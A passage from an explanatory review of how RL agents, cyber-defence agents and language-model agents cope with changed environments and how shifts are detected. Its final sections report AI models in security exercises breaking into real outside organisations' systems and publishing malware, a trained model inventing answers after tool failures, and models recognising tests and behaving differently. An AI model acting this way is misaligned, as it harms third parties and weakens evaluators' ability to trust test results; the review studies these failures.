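4. After an alarm, restore the affected machine to a known safe state. If the attacker has switched to a familiar strategy, switch to the policy trained against that strategy.

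A lookup table is practical here because states are discrete. Each state has 52 bits, four per machine, which allows about 4.5 quadrillion states, but only a small fraction ever occur.

Samaddar and colleagues first tested the monitor against the two scripted attackers in its records, Meander and B-line. Every alarm it raised was false, in that the attacker had not changed.

| Threshold | Meander episodes with an alarm | B-line episodes with an alarm |
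|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 782 of 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

With a threshold of 0, the monitor raises an alarm only for transitions it has never recorded. A threshold of 0.00001 corresponds to ten occurrences among the million recorded transitions, and every episode against Meander contained at least one transition that rare. Long episodes normally include rare events, so Samaddar and colleagues used a threshold of 0 from then on.

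The next test used RedSwitch, the attacker that starts as Meander and becomes B-line partway through. The monitor raised an alarm one step after the switch. With the restore, the defender met at most two unfamiliar transitions per episode. Without it, unfamiliar transitions continued even after the defender had changed to its B-line policy, probably because Meander had already taken over machines that B-line would have left alone, so the network was in a state that the B-line records did not contain.

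In the last test, the defender had no policy or records for B-line. The monitor still detected the switch promptly, but unfamiliar transitions remained frequent, because the defender had no suitable policy to change to. A person would need to take over in this situation. Samaddar and colleagues list handover to experts as a goal, but their tests used only the automatic restore.

The evidence does not fully support Samaddar and colleagues' conclusion that the monitor can assure safety. The switching tests count unfamiliar transitions, and a low count shows that the network returned to familiar states, which may include states with compromised machines. An attacker could also keep to transitions already in the records, and the records for Meander and B-line partly overlap. All the tests took place in the simulator, and the researchers note that a real network may behave differently.

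### Changed, harmful or broken?

A detectable change may be harmless. In the mildest tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, the noise lowered the return of an agent trained with it by only about 1%. When that noise was in the sensor readings and became correlated over time, DEXTER still detected the change in the pole-balancing task with an AUROC of at least 0.81. The Vanderbilt monitor would also raise an alarm if a harmless software update produced a transition it had never recorded. To tell whether a change matters, an operator needs a measure of performance, such as the amount of dirt collected per run.

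Harmful changes can also go undetected. None of the 15 detectors in the November tests uses the reward, so none could detect that a household now cares more about quiet than speed. Mittag and colleagues confirmed that changing only the reward left the detectors' scores exactly the same. They detected the change with a cumulative sum that included the reward, but many deployed agents receive no reward. A detector that examines single images would also miss the mirrored camera from the first section, because mirroring left the proportions of "left" and "right" images unchanged.

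Even a correct alarm about a harmful change may not identify the cause. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the density detector was best at detecting engines that repeated an old command. It had no information about the engines and responded only to the unusual positions and speeds that resulted. Mittag and colleagues caution against treating such a detection as a diagnosis. A gust of wind could have produced a similar score. *RAPT* (2026) combines detection with failure diagnosis for humanoid robots.

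The right remedy depends on what caused the alarm. If an intruder set off a network defender's alarm, restoring the machine may remove the intruder. If the alarm went off because a logging service stopped sending alerts, restoring the machine interrupts someone's work and still leaves the defender without alerts.

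## How well do cybersecurity agents transfer beyond their training simulators?

Network defence breaks several standard assumptions at once. The attacker hides, so the defender sees alerts instead of compromises, and ordinary work sets off alerts too. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes a test network in which an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks just like an intruder's. The network changes as people add machines and update software, and privacy and access limits make data from real networks scarce. A wrong action may interrupt people's work, and failing to act may leave an intruder in place.

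Trial and error on a live network would be slow as well as risky. With default settings, the defenders McFadden and colleagues trained in MiniCAGE took 2 to 2.5 million steps for their performance to level off. At the pace of Du and Kiekintveld's network, one decision every five seconds, 2.5 million steps would take about 145 days. Most researchers therefore train defenders in simulators, and many test them only there.

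### The 66-paper review

McFadden and colleagues searched for papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found 1,603. They kept the 363 that either appeared in leading conferences or journals, or came from reputable publishers and had more than ten citations a year. They then removed surveys, papers on multi-agent systems and papers on other topics, which left 66 published between 2018 and 2025.

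Two reviewers independently judged whether each of 11 pitfalls was present, partly present or absent in each paper. They agreed on 81.5% of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict where the evidence was ambiguous. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

| Pitfall | Papers fully affected | Papers partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 |
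| Missing settings for the learning algorithm | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of how much training runs vary | 38 | 6 |
| Unaddressed partial observability | 20 | 20 |
| Incomplete definition of the task | 4 | 35 |
| Unhandled non-stationarity | 23 | 13 |
| Unclear whether the policy or its environment produced the gains | 15 | 18 |
| Weak case for using reinforcement learning at all | 8 | 21 |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
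| Incorrect model of the task | 17 | 6 |
| Unrealistic assumptions about deployment | 10 | 9 |

The average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper includes partial cases, and it drops to about 3 when only full cases are counted. Several of the most common pitfalls also concern reporting, and a paper that omits its settings can still describe a sound agent.

Two weaknesses in the table are directly relevant to deployment. Nineteen papers make unrealistic assumptions, such as that the agent will have accurate labels in real time, and six of them acknowledge the problem. Even more papers, 36, fail to fully handle non-stationarity.

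The sample favours prominent work, and only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, while 30 are about detecting intrusions or evading detection. It also excludes multi-agent systems, and so leaves out work on teams of defenders like those in CAGE 4. McFadden and colleagues drew up their list of pitfalls after reading 37 of the same papers, so some of the high counts are unsurprising. They don't publish their verdicts on individual papers, so outsiders can't check them.

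### An easy test can hide a difference

An oversimplified environment can make two unequal agents look the same. McFadden and colleagues showed this with SQIRL, an agent that tests web applications for SQL injection. This flaw lets a user's input alter a database query. Many applications sanitise input by removing or neutralising suspicious parts. One version of the agent trained on flaws with and without sanitisation, and the other only on flaws without it. The table gives the share of flaws each version found over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

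| Training | Tested without sanitisation | Tested with sanitisation |
|---|---|---|
| With and without sanitisation | 88.5% (85.4–91.6) | 41.1% (33.9–48.4) |
| Without sanitisation only | 88.7% (85.5–91.9) | 29.8% (22.9–36.8) |

In a test without sanitisation, the agents would have appeared equally good, with success rates of nearly 90%. With sanitisation, the agent that had practised on it scored 11 percentage points higher than the other, although the intervals overlap slightly. Even that agent's success rate was 47 points lower than without sanitisation, so most of the drop seems to come from the task being harder rather than unfamiliar. The benchmark has only ten test cases, so the percentages may not hold for other applications.

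### Networks of a different size

Changing the size of a computer network can stop a policy from running at all. Adding a fourteenth machine to MiniCAGE would raise the defender's input from 78 numbers to 84 and its possible actions from 53 to 57. A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so developers would have to rebuild and retrain it.

An entity-based policy treats the computer network as a list of machines. It applies the same weights to each machine's features and scores the actions for each one, so the list can be any length. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, 2024) presents such a policy built with a Transformer, which can relate every machine to every other. In the Yawning Titan simulator, it did significantly better than a standard neural network when training covered many layouts of the same size, and about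 equally well when training covered a single layout. Entity-based policies don't need to know how the machines connect, as *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) notes, while graph neural networks use those connections.

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, combine a graph network with a short list of actions. Their design, TERLA, works as follows:

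1. Convert the observation into a graph of the machines and their alerts.
2. Pass the graph through a network that adds up information across machines and outputs 70 numbers, however many machines there are.
3. Let a policy trained with PPO choose one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host".
4. Use a fixed rule to pick the machine. One with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection counts as most compromised.

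TERLA was tested in CAGE 4, where five defenders protect separate segments of a network. Four segments have up to 16 machines each and the fifth has up to 48. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes.

| Defender | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| Ordinary PPO, one policy per segment | −2,825 | 912 |
| TERLA, one policy per segment | −2,773 | 917 |
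| TERLA, one policy for all segments | −2,048 | 799 |

With one policy per segment, TERLA did about as well as ordinary PPO but acted in only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO. Sharing one policy across all five segments raised the score, probably because the policy could learn from all of them. This policy was trained and tested on the same five segments, so the result shows that one policy can defend segments of different sizes, but not that it can defend a network it wasn't trained on.

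TERLA's performance also comes partly from its hand-written rule for picking a machine. PPO with TERLA's training rewards but without the rule or the graph scored −6,300, barely better than taking no action. Dudman and Bull attribute this to the agent's inability to target actions well. The rule relies on informative alerts, so false alerts could send the defender to the wrong machine.

### The same network with new addresses

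Some agents can fail when only the IP addresses on a network change. An IP address identifies a machine, and administrators sometimes reassign addresses without changing what any machine does. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in NetSecGame, a simulator in which an attacking agent has 100 steps to find some data and copy it out of a company network. They made six versions of one network that differed only in their addresses, trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth.

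| Agent | Help with the new network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 6% |
| DQN, two versions | Inputs without addresses | 2% and 3% |
| DDQN, a variant of DQN | None | 0% |
| Reptile, a meta-learning method | Practice on the new network | 3% |
| MAML | Practice on the new network | 40% |
| Language model with smaller trained models | General knowledge and traces from the training networks | 52% |
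| Conceptual Q-learning | Descriptions of machines by role | 66% |
| Language model alone (ReAct) | General knowledge | 95% |

DDQN is the clearest case of dependence on addresses. It uses a language-model encoder to turn a text description of the network into numbers. When Ondřej and colleagues encoded the same situations with four different address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters, so familiar situations looked new to the agent. It is less clear how much skill the agent lost, because the paper reports its success rate on the training networks as 100% in one section and zero in another.

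The DQN result is harder to explain. Both versions of DQN succeeded in 25–35% of episodes when they trained and tested on a single network, but in only 2–3% when they trained on five versions of the network and tested on the sixth. Yet their inputs contain no addresses, only things like the number of services on a machine, so new addresses alone should have made no difference. Unstable training across the five network versions may be a better explanation than memorised addresses.

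Conceptual Q-learning replaces each address with a description, such as an internal machine that offers a certain service. The method transferred to the new network, but it required 331,000 training episodes and many hand-written rules. Only MAML and Reptile were allowed to learn on the test network. MAML practiced there for 150 episodes before it was tested, which an agent that must work on its first attempt cannot do.

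The ReAct agent uses the language model gpt-oss-120b without any training on these networks. It won 250 of 263 episodes, and in 12 of its 13 failures it ran out of attempts after repeated invalid actions. The agent that combined the same language model with smaller trained models won 52% of episodes both on the new network and on one of the training networks, so its lower score reflects weaker play in general, not a failure to transfer.

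Ondřej and colleagues caution that the agents differ in how much computation they need, their prior knowledge and their hand-written help, so the table compares whole designs and doesn't isolate the learning methods. The table also covers only one unseen set of addresses.

### From one simulator to another

Two simulators may also describe the same kind of network in different terms. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) wrote a translation layer that expresses each simulator's observations and actions as stages of an attack. An attacking policy trained through this layer in the simulator CyberWheel won 99.1% of episodes there, but only 47.4% in NetSecGame. A random policy won 0.2%, so the trained policy kept much of its skill, but its CyberWheel score was a poor predictor of its NetSecGame score.

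They then added an encoder trained to make observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart. The gap shrank from 52 points to 15, which Saika and colleagues present as evidence of better transfer. However, the gap narrowed because success in CyberWheel fell to 60.5%, while success in NetSecGame was no higher, at 45.2%. The encoder was far more useful in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, where the policy won all 20 test episodes with it and none without it.

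### Tests on running software

A simulator calculates the effects of an action from its own rules. An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so commands can fail, arrive late or have side effects. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early report on CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, in which policies trained in simulation had a 66% success rate in the matching emulator. Hicks and colleagues describe a British defence programme that tried to move an agent from its PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. They cite a report of some success after extensive engineering work.

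*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad et al., 2026) provides the most informative test. It used a cyber range (an emulated network for exercises and experiments) with 37 virtual machines. In each episode, an automated attacker had two hours, and the defender could shut machines down or isolate them from other parts of the network. Two learned defenders had trained in a simplified simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives.

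Each machine had ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A compromised machine added its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the defender's penalty at every step, and a machine the defender had shut down added its availability rating. Isolating a machine added half as much as shutting it down. The table gives average total penalties (lower is better) with simulated office workers on the network.

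| Defender | Attacker on a direct route to the payroll server | Attacker that explores widely |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Rule that responds to every recognised sign of attack | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, perfect alerts in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, imperfect alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The defender trained on perfect alerts did worse than both the simple rule and doing nothing. It limited the attacker's damage, but 89% of its penalty against the direct attacker came from its own shutdowns and isolations. With office workers present, the alert system produced false signs of each type of attack in about 3.3% of steps, and this defender had never seen a false alert in training. Adding a 1% error rate to the simulator cut the penalty by 56% against the direct attacker and by 40% against the exploring one.

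Doing nothing still incurred the lowest penalty of any automated response to the direct attacker, which compromised few valuable machines. The human operators incurred low penalties against both attackers because they were much better at ignoring false alerts. Only five people took part, three against one attacker and two against the other, so their averages are rough. Nyberg and colleagues describe their approach as "still far from being practical" for a real organisation.

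The learned defenders coped with small changes in the network. They represent the network as a database of machines and relationships, so they can handle networks of different sizes. Randomly removing some of three minor machines did not significantly change their performance.

Du and Kiekintveld train their defender, FOE-Dreamer, directly in an emulated network of eight machines rather than in a separate simulator. FOE-Dreamer learns a model of the network from its own experience and trains mostly inside that model. One part of the model represents the effects of the defender's actions and another represents users' activity, while a separate neural network infers the attacker's behaviour. After three days of training with eight copies of the emulated network, FOE-Dreamer's average loss was 48 against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bold one. The losses were 102 and 76 for Rainbow, an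 improved form of DQN given the same training time, and 138 and 88 for a set of hand-written rules.

These results show that training on running software is feasible for a small network. However, the attackers followed two fixed scripts, and FOE-Dreamer's training used a record of the attacker's true actions, which is available on a test network but not during a real intrusion. Du and Kiekintveld also don't compare FOE-Dreamer with a policy trained in a conventional simulator, so the benefit of skipping the simulator is unknown.

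They call their emulated network "operational", but say they don't mean a production network with real users and attackers. None of these studies reports a learned defender in production, and Rice and colleagues knew of none either. An organisation could be using one privately, but there is no published record of its performance.

### Simple or realistic simulators?

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between simulation and reality into two gaps. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated machines, users and attackers and their real counterparts. The modelling gap arises when designers turn a network's activity into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Training on a live network would remove the virtualisation gap, but an agent would still learn the wrong behaviour from a badly chosen reward.

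Their recommendations address both gaps:

- Begin with the smallest problem that keeps the important causes and effects. Check it against emulated or real software before adding detail.
- Give the agent only information that monitoring tools could supply. A simulator that reveals which machines are compromised trains the agent to rely on something it won't have.
- Allow actions to take different lengths of time and to overlap. If the simulator uses turns, test whether changing their order harms the policy, as it did in MiniCAGE.
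- Include attackers that vary and adapt, and users whose normal work causes misleading alerts. Without realistic users, a defender may learn to block legitimate traffic.
- Keep the reward simple, and measure separately how often attackers reach each machine and what the defender does about it.

The advice comes from a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. It is expert judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison. Four of the paper's authors also worked on the 66-paper review, so the agreement between the two is not independent support.

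The main argument for simple simulators is speed. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs per method, and 20 or more for stronger claims. Twenty runs of 2.5 million steps would take almost eight years on a single emulated network with five-second steps. A fast simulator also lets researchers change one assumption at a time, which is how the MiniCAGE experiments isolated the effect of action order. In the cyber range, 134 two-hour episodes took more than 11 days of running time and included only about 30 for each automated defender.

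Realistic environments can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. In the cyber range, an early version of the isolation command also stopped a machine from sending alerts, so the defender couldn't see what happened there next. The simulated workers switched machines back on after the defender shut them down, until the researchers disabled that ability. The machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software by mistake, and nobody noticed during the experiment. As a result, the defender could never expel the attacker completely, although it could in the simulator.

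Hicks and colleagues warn that a custom simulator of medium realism may add needless complexity and still get the dynamics wrong. The cyber-range results support doing most training in a simple simulator and testing regularly on running software to find out what the simulator lacks. Adding simulated alert errors was a small change, but it roughly halved the learned defender's costs against the direct attacker. An obvious next experiment would be to raise the false-alert rate in training from 1% to the 3.3% measured on the range.

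## Which training assumptions break for language model agents?

Language models can also act as agents by writing commands that other software carries out. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning in simulated settings, which hold as many details constant as a network simulator does.

### How the training works

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its policy gives a probability for each possible next token. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a model to answer questions about places in Beijing. It had 12 tools, such as one that finds the name belonging to a phone number. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that works roughly as follows:

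1. Give the model a question and a description of each tool.
2. When the model writes a complete tool call, pause it, run the tool and add the result to the text.
3. Grade the final answer automatically. Here, a correct answer earned 0.8 and the right format 0.2.
4. Collect several attempts at the same question and subtract their average reward from each one's reward.
5. Make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely, and those in worse ones less likely.

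If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each successful attempt +0.75 and each of the others −0.25.

The tools, the software that runs them, the grader and the simulated setting stay the same during this training. Here, the setting was a database of real places in Beijing, with their names and phone numbers replaced by random strings, and every question had an answer. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, a tool that works differently changes the dynamics, a new output format changes the observations, and a new grader changes the reward.

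### Two programs with different probabilities

One program usually generates the attempts and another computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but they round differently, and the first handles tokens one at a time while the second handles a whole text in parallel. The two programs therefore give slightly different probabilities for the same token, as *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains. This shift in policy implementation makes training off-policy, meaning that the model learns from attempts by a slightly different policy from the one being updated.

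Suppose the generating program chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, while the training program gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the attempts average 0.8, although the policy in the training program would average 0.9. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each result by a ratio:

k = p / q

Here p is the token's probability in the training program and q is its probability in the generating program. The ratio p/q is 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B, so the corrected average is 0.8 × 1.125 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0 = 0.9.

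The correction is right on average, but a few extreme ratios can dominate an update. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that token probabilities differ little on average, but that the difference for a single token can reach 1.0, the maximum possible. The ratio for a whole text is the product of its token ratios, so small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the ratio for the text would be about 21,000.

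Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the disagreement between the programs from the model's confidence in the token:

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If e^ε is 3, the ratio is 2 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. They measured ε in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The average of e^ε was about 7, but the average of its square was about 9 million. Their bound on the noise in an exactly corrected update was more than 20 times the bound without any correction.

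Developers therefore usually cap the ratio or discard tokens where it is too large. A fixed cap of 2 takes effect when e^ε exceeds 3 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99, e^ε must exceed 101. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which takes effect at the same level of disagreement however confident the model is. With this cap, each of three mixture-of-experts models had a higher average score on five mathematics benchmarks than with any other correction tested. Without a lower limit on 1 − p, however, rounding error was enough to trigger the cap for near-certain tokens, and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

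PPO's usual limit on updates doesn't solve the problem. It compares new and old probabilities that both come from the training program, so it doesn't measure the difference between the two programs (*QaRL*, 2026).

Correcting the updates also leaves a gap in deployment, because training finds weights that suit the training program, but users get answers from the generating program. Qi and colleagues prefer to remove the mismatch by changing the number format from the common BF16 to FP16. After 1, the next number BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, while in FP16 it is about 1.0010. FP16 covers a smaller range, but its finer steps reduce the differences between the programs' results. In their tests, FP16 made training more stable and improved results across several algorithms and model families. It also avoids the extra computation that some corrections need, which they put at about 25% of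 the computation used in training.

Qi and colleagues call rounding the root cause of the mismatch. Yu and colleagues found that rounding accounts for the many small disagreements in a mixture-of-experts model, but that the extreme ones grow when the generation and training programs choose different experts. These findings are compatible because a tiny rounding difference can change which expert is chosen. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) therefore records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them when computing updates. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), reusing the experts also reduces the error from learning on attempts that slightly older weights produced. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) leaves the mismatch in place and proposes a training objective designed for off-policy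 data.

### Agents in environments they did not train on

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in four others without further training. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks (AlfWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained.

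| Trained in | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of 41.5 points on the tasks it trained on and 3.4 points on other tasks. Gains transferred best between similar tasks. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box.

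The worst result came from training on BabyAI, which cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the model came to depend on a list that WebShop doesn't provide. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model also trained with that list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Training in several environments worked better. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 after training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. Developers can therefore add environments one after another without necessarily losing earlier skills, but they still have to know which ones to add.

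### Changed tools

Lv and colleagues kept the task the same but changed the tools, the requests or the results. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked examples. Before any changes, the 7-billion-parameter models trained with these methods answered 91% and 82% of questions correctly, respectively. The table shows how much of that accuracy each model kept after a change. The third and fourth rows are averages across tests on three tools.

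| Change | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical registration replaces map queries | 96% | 72% |
| A tool uses a new price formula | 101% | 84% |
| A tool tells the model to use another tool | 98% | 70% |
| A tool returns nothing | 68% | 67% |
| Irrelevant detail surrounds the request | 67% | 91% |
| Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 48% | 48% |

The medical test changed the names, descriptions and data, but each new tool had the same inputs and outputs as an old one. The 96% therefore shows that the model could recognise a familiar structure under new names, but not that it could handle any new set of tools. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, says that a model must understand the documentation of unfamiliar tools to use them, rather than rely on memorised call patterns.

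In the last row, a tool that had looked up a name from a phone number now looked up a phone number from a name, and the documentation described the new behavior. Both models often followed the old sequence of steps anyway. The model trained with reinforcement learning had learned to respond to errors and new instructions, but not to rebuild its plan from the documentation. It also handled wordy requests worse than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, so neither method was more robust overall.

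Another assumption was that every task had a solution. When a necessary tool failed and had no alternative, the model trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer. Lv and colleagues link this to a reward that never favoured stopping.

In supervised fine-tuning, adding altered examples to the training data raised the refusal rate on such tasks from 0.2% to 99.6%. The model still answered most solvable questions in the other tests, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. But the added examples included fatal tool errors much like those in the test, and the remedy was not tested with reinforcement learning in this experiment.

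### When the simulation was real

A prompt can also be wrong about the agent's setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude language models were given security exercises, all built by the same outside partner. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open. In each case, Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

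In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the configuration error was the immediate cause but had also exposed a failure in the models' behaviour. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task even when this could do harm.

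The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of it, which judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the results as real for only 1% of its actions.

This comparison alone does not prove bias, because the separate copies had not seen the earlier context, including the false statement about internet access. If that statement made a simulation 99% likely, and each independent clue was ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the probability that the internet was real should rise to 9% after one clue, 50% after two and 91% after three. The false statement could therefore justify the model's initial conclusion, but not why it kept that conclusion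 through a long run of such clues.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. When told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, it dropped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

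A false belief about the internet doesn't explain every case. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut its rate of engaging with the target from 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero. In a separate UK government test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

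The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) attributes the incidents to the supply of evaluations rather than to four separate model failures. Proper isolation would have prevented them, but the replays show that the models' choices also mattered.

Anthropic found no single root cause in training, but suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the setting was simulated, which was true in those episodes. This behaviour did not increase during training, so Anthropic does not conclude that training consistently rewarded it.

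Anthropic says that leaving out some environments designed to teach appropriate limits probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. A version trained from the same midpoint with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests predict a model's behaviour in deployment less reliably if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of situations it believes are tests and 10% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In deployment, where it believes every situation is real, the rate is 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise, but it would still be far below the deployment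 rate.

Such suspicion is common. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts. Counts like this are only a rough guide to how often a model recognises a test. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than an earlier model, but *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same summary, attributes this more to additional refusals and their wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

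Tests can also overstate harmful behavior, because a model may act more harmfully when it treats its environment as simulated. Anthropic recreated the security exercises in a simulation and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Claude Opus 5 and 33% with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly describing the environment as simulated. Their rates might be lower on systems they treated as real, but the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can also describe a real system as simulated.

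Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Its earlier tests had not included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added such exercises, but a model that recognises them as tests could still behave differently in deployment.
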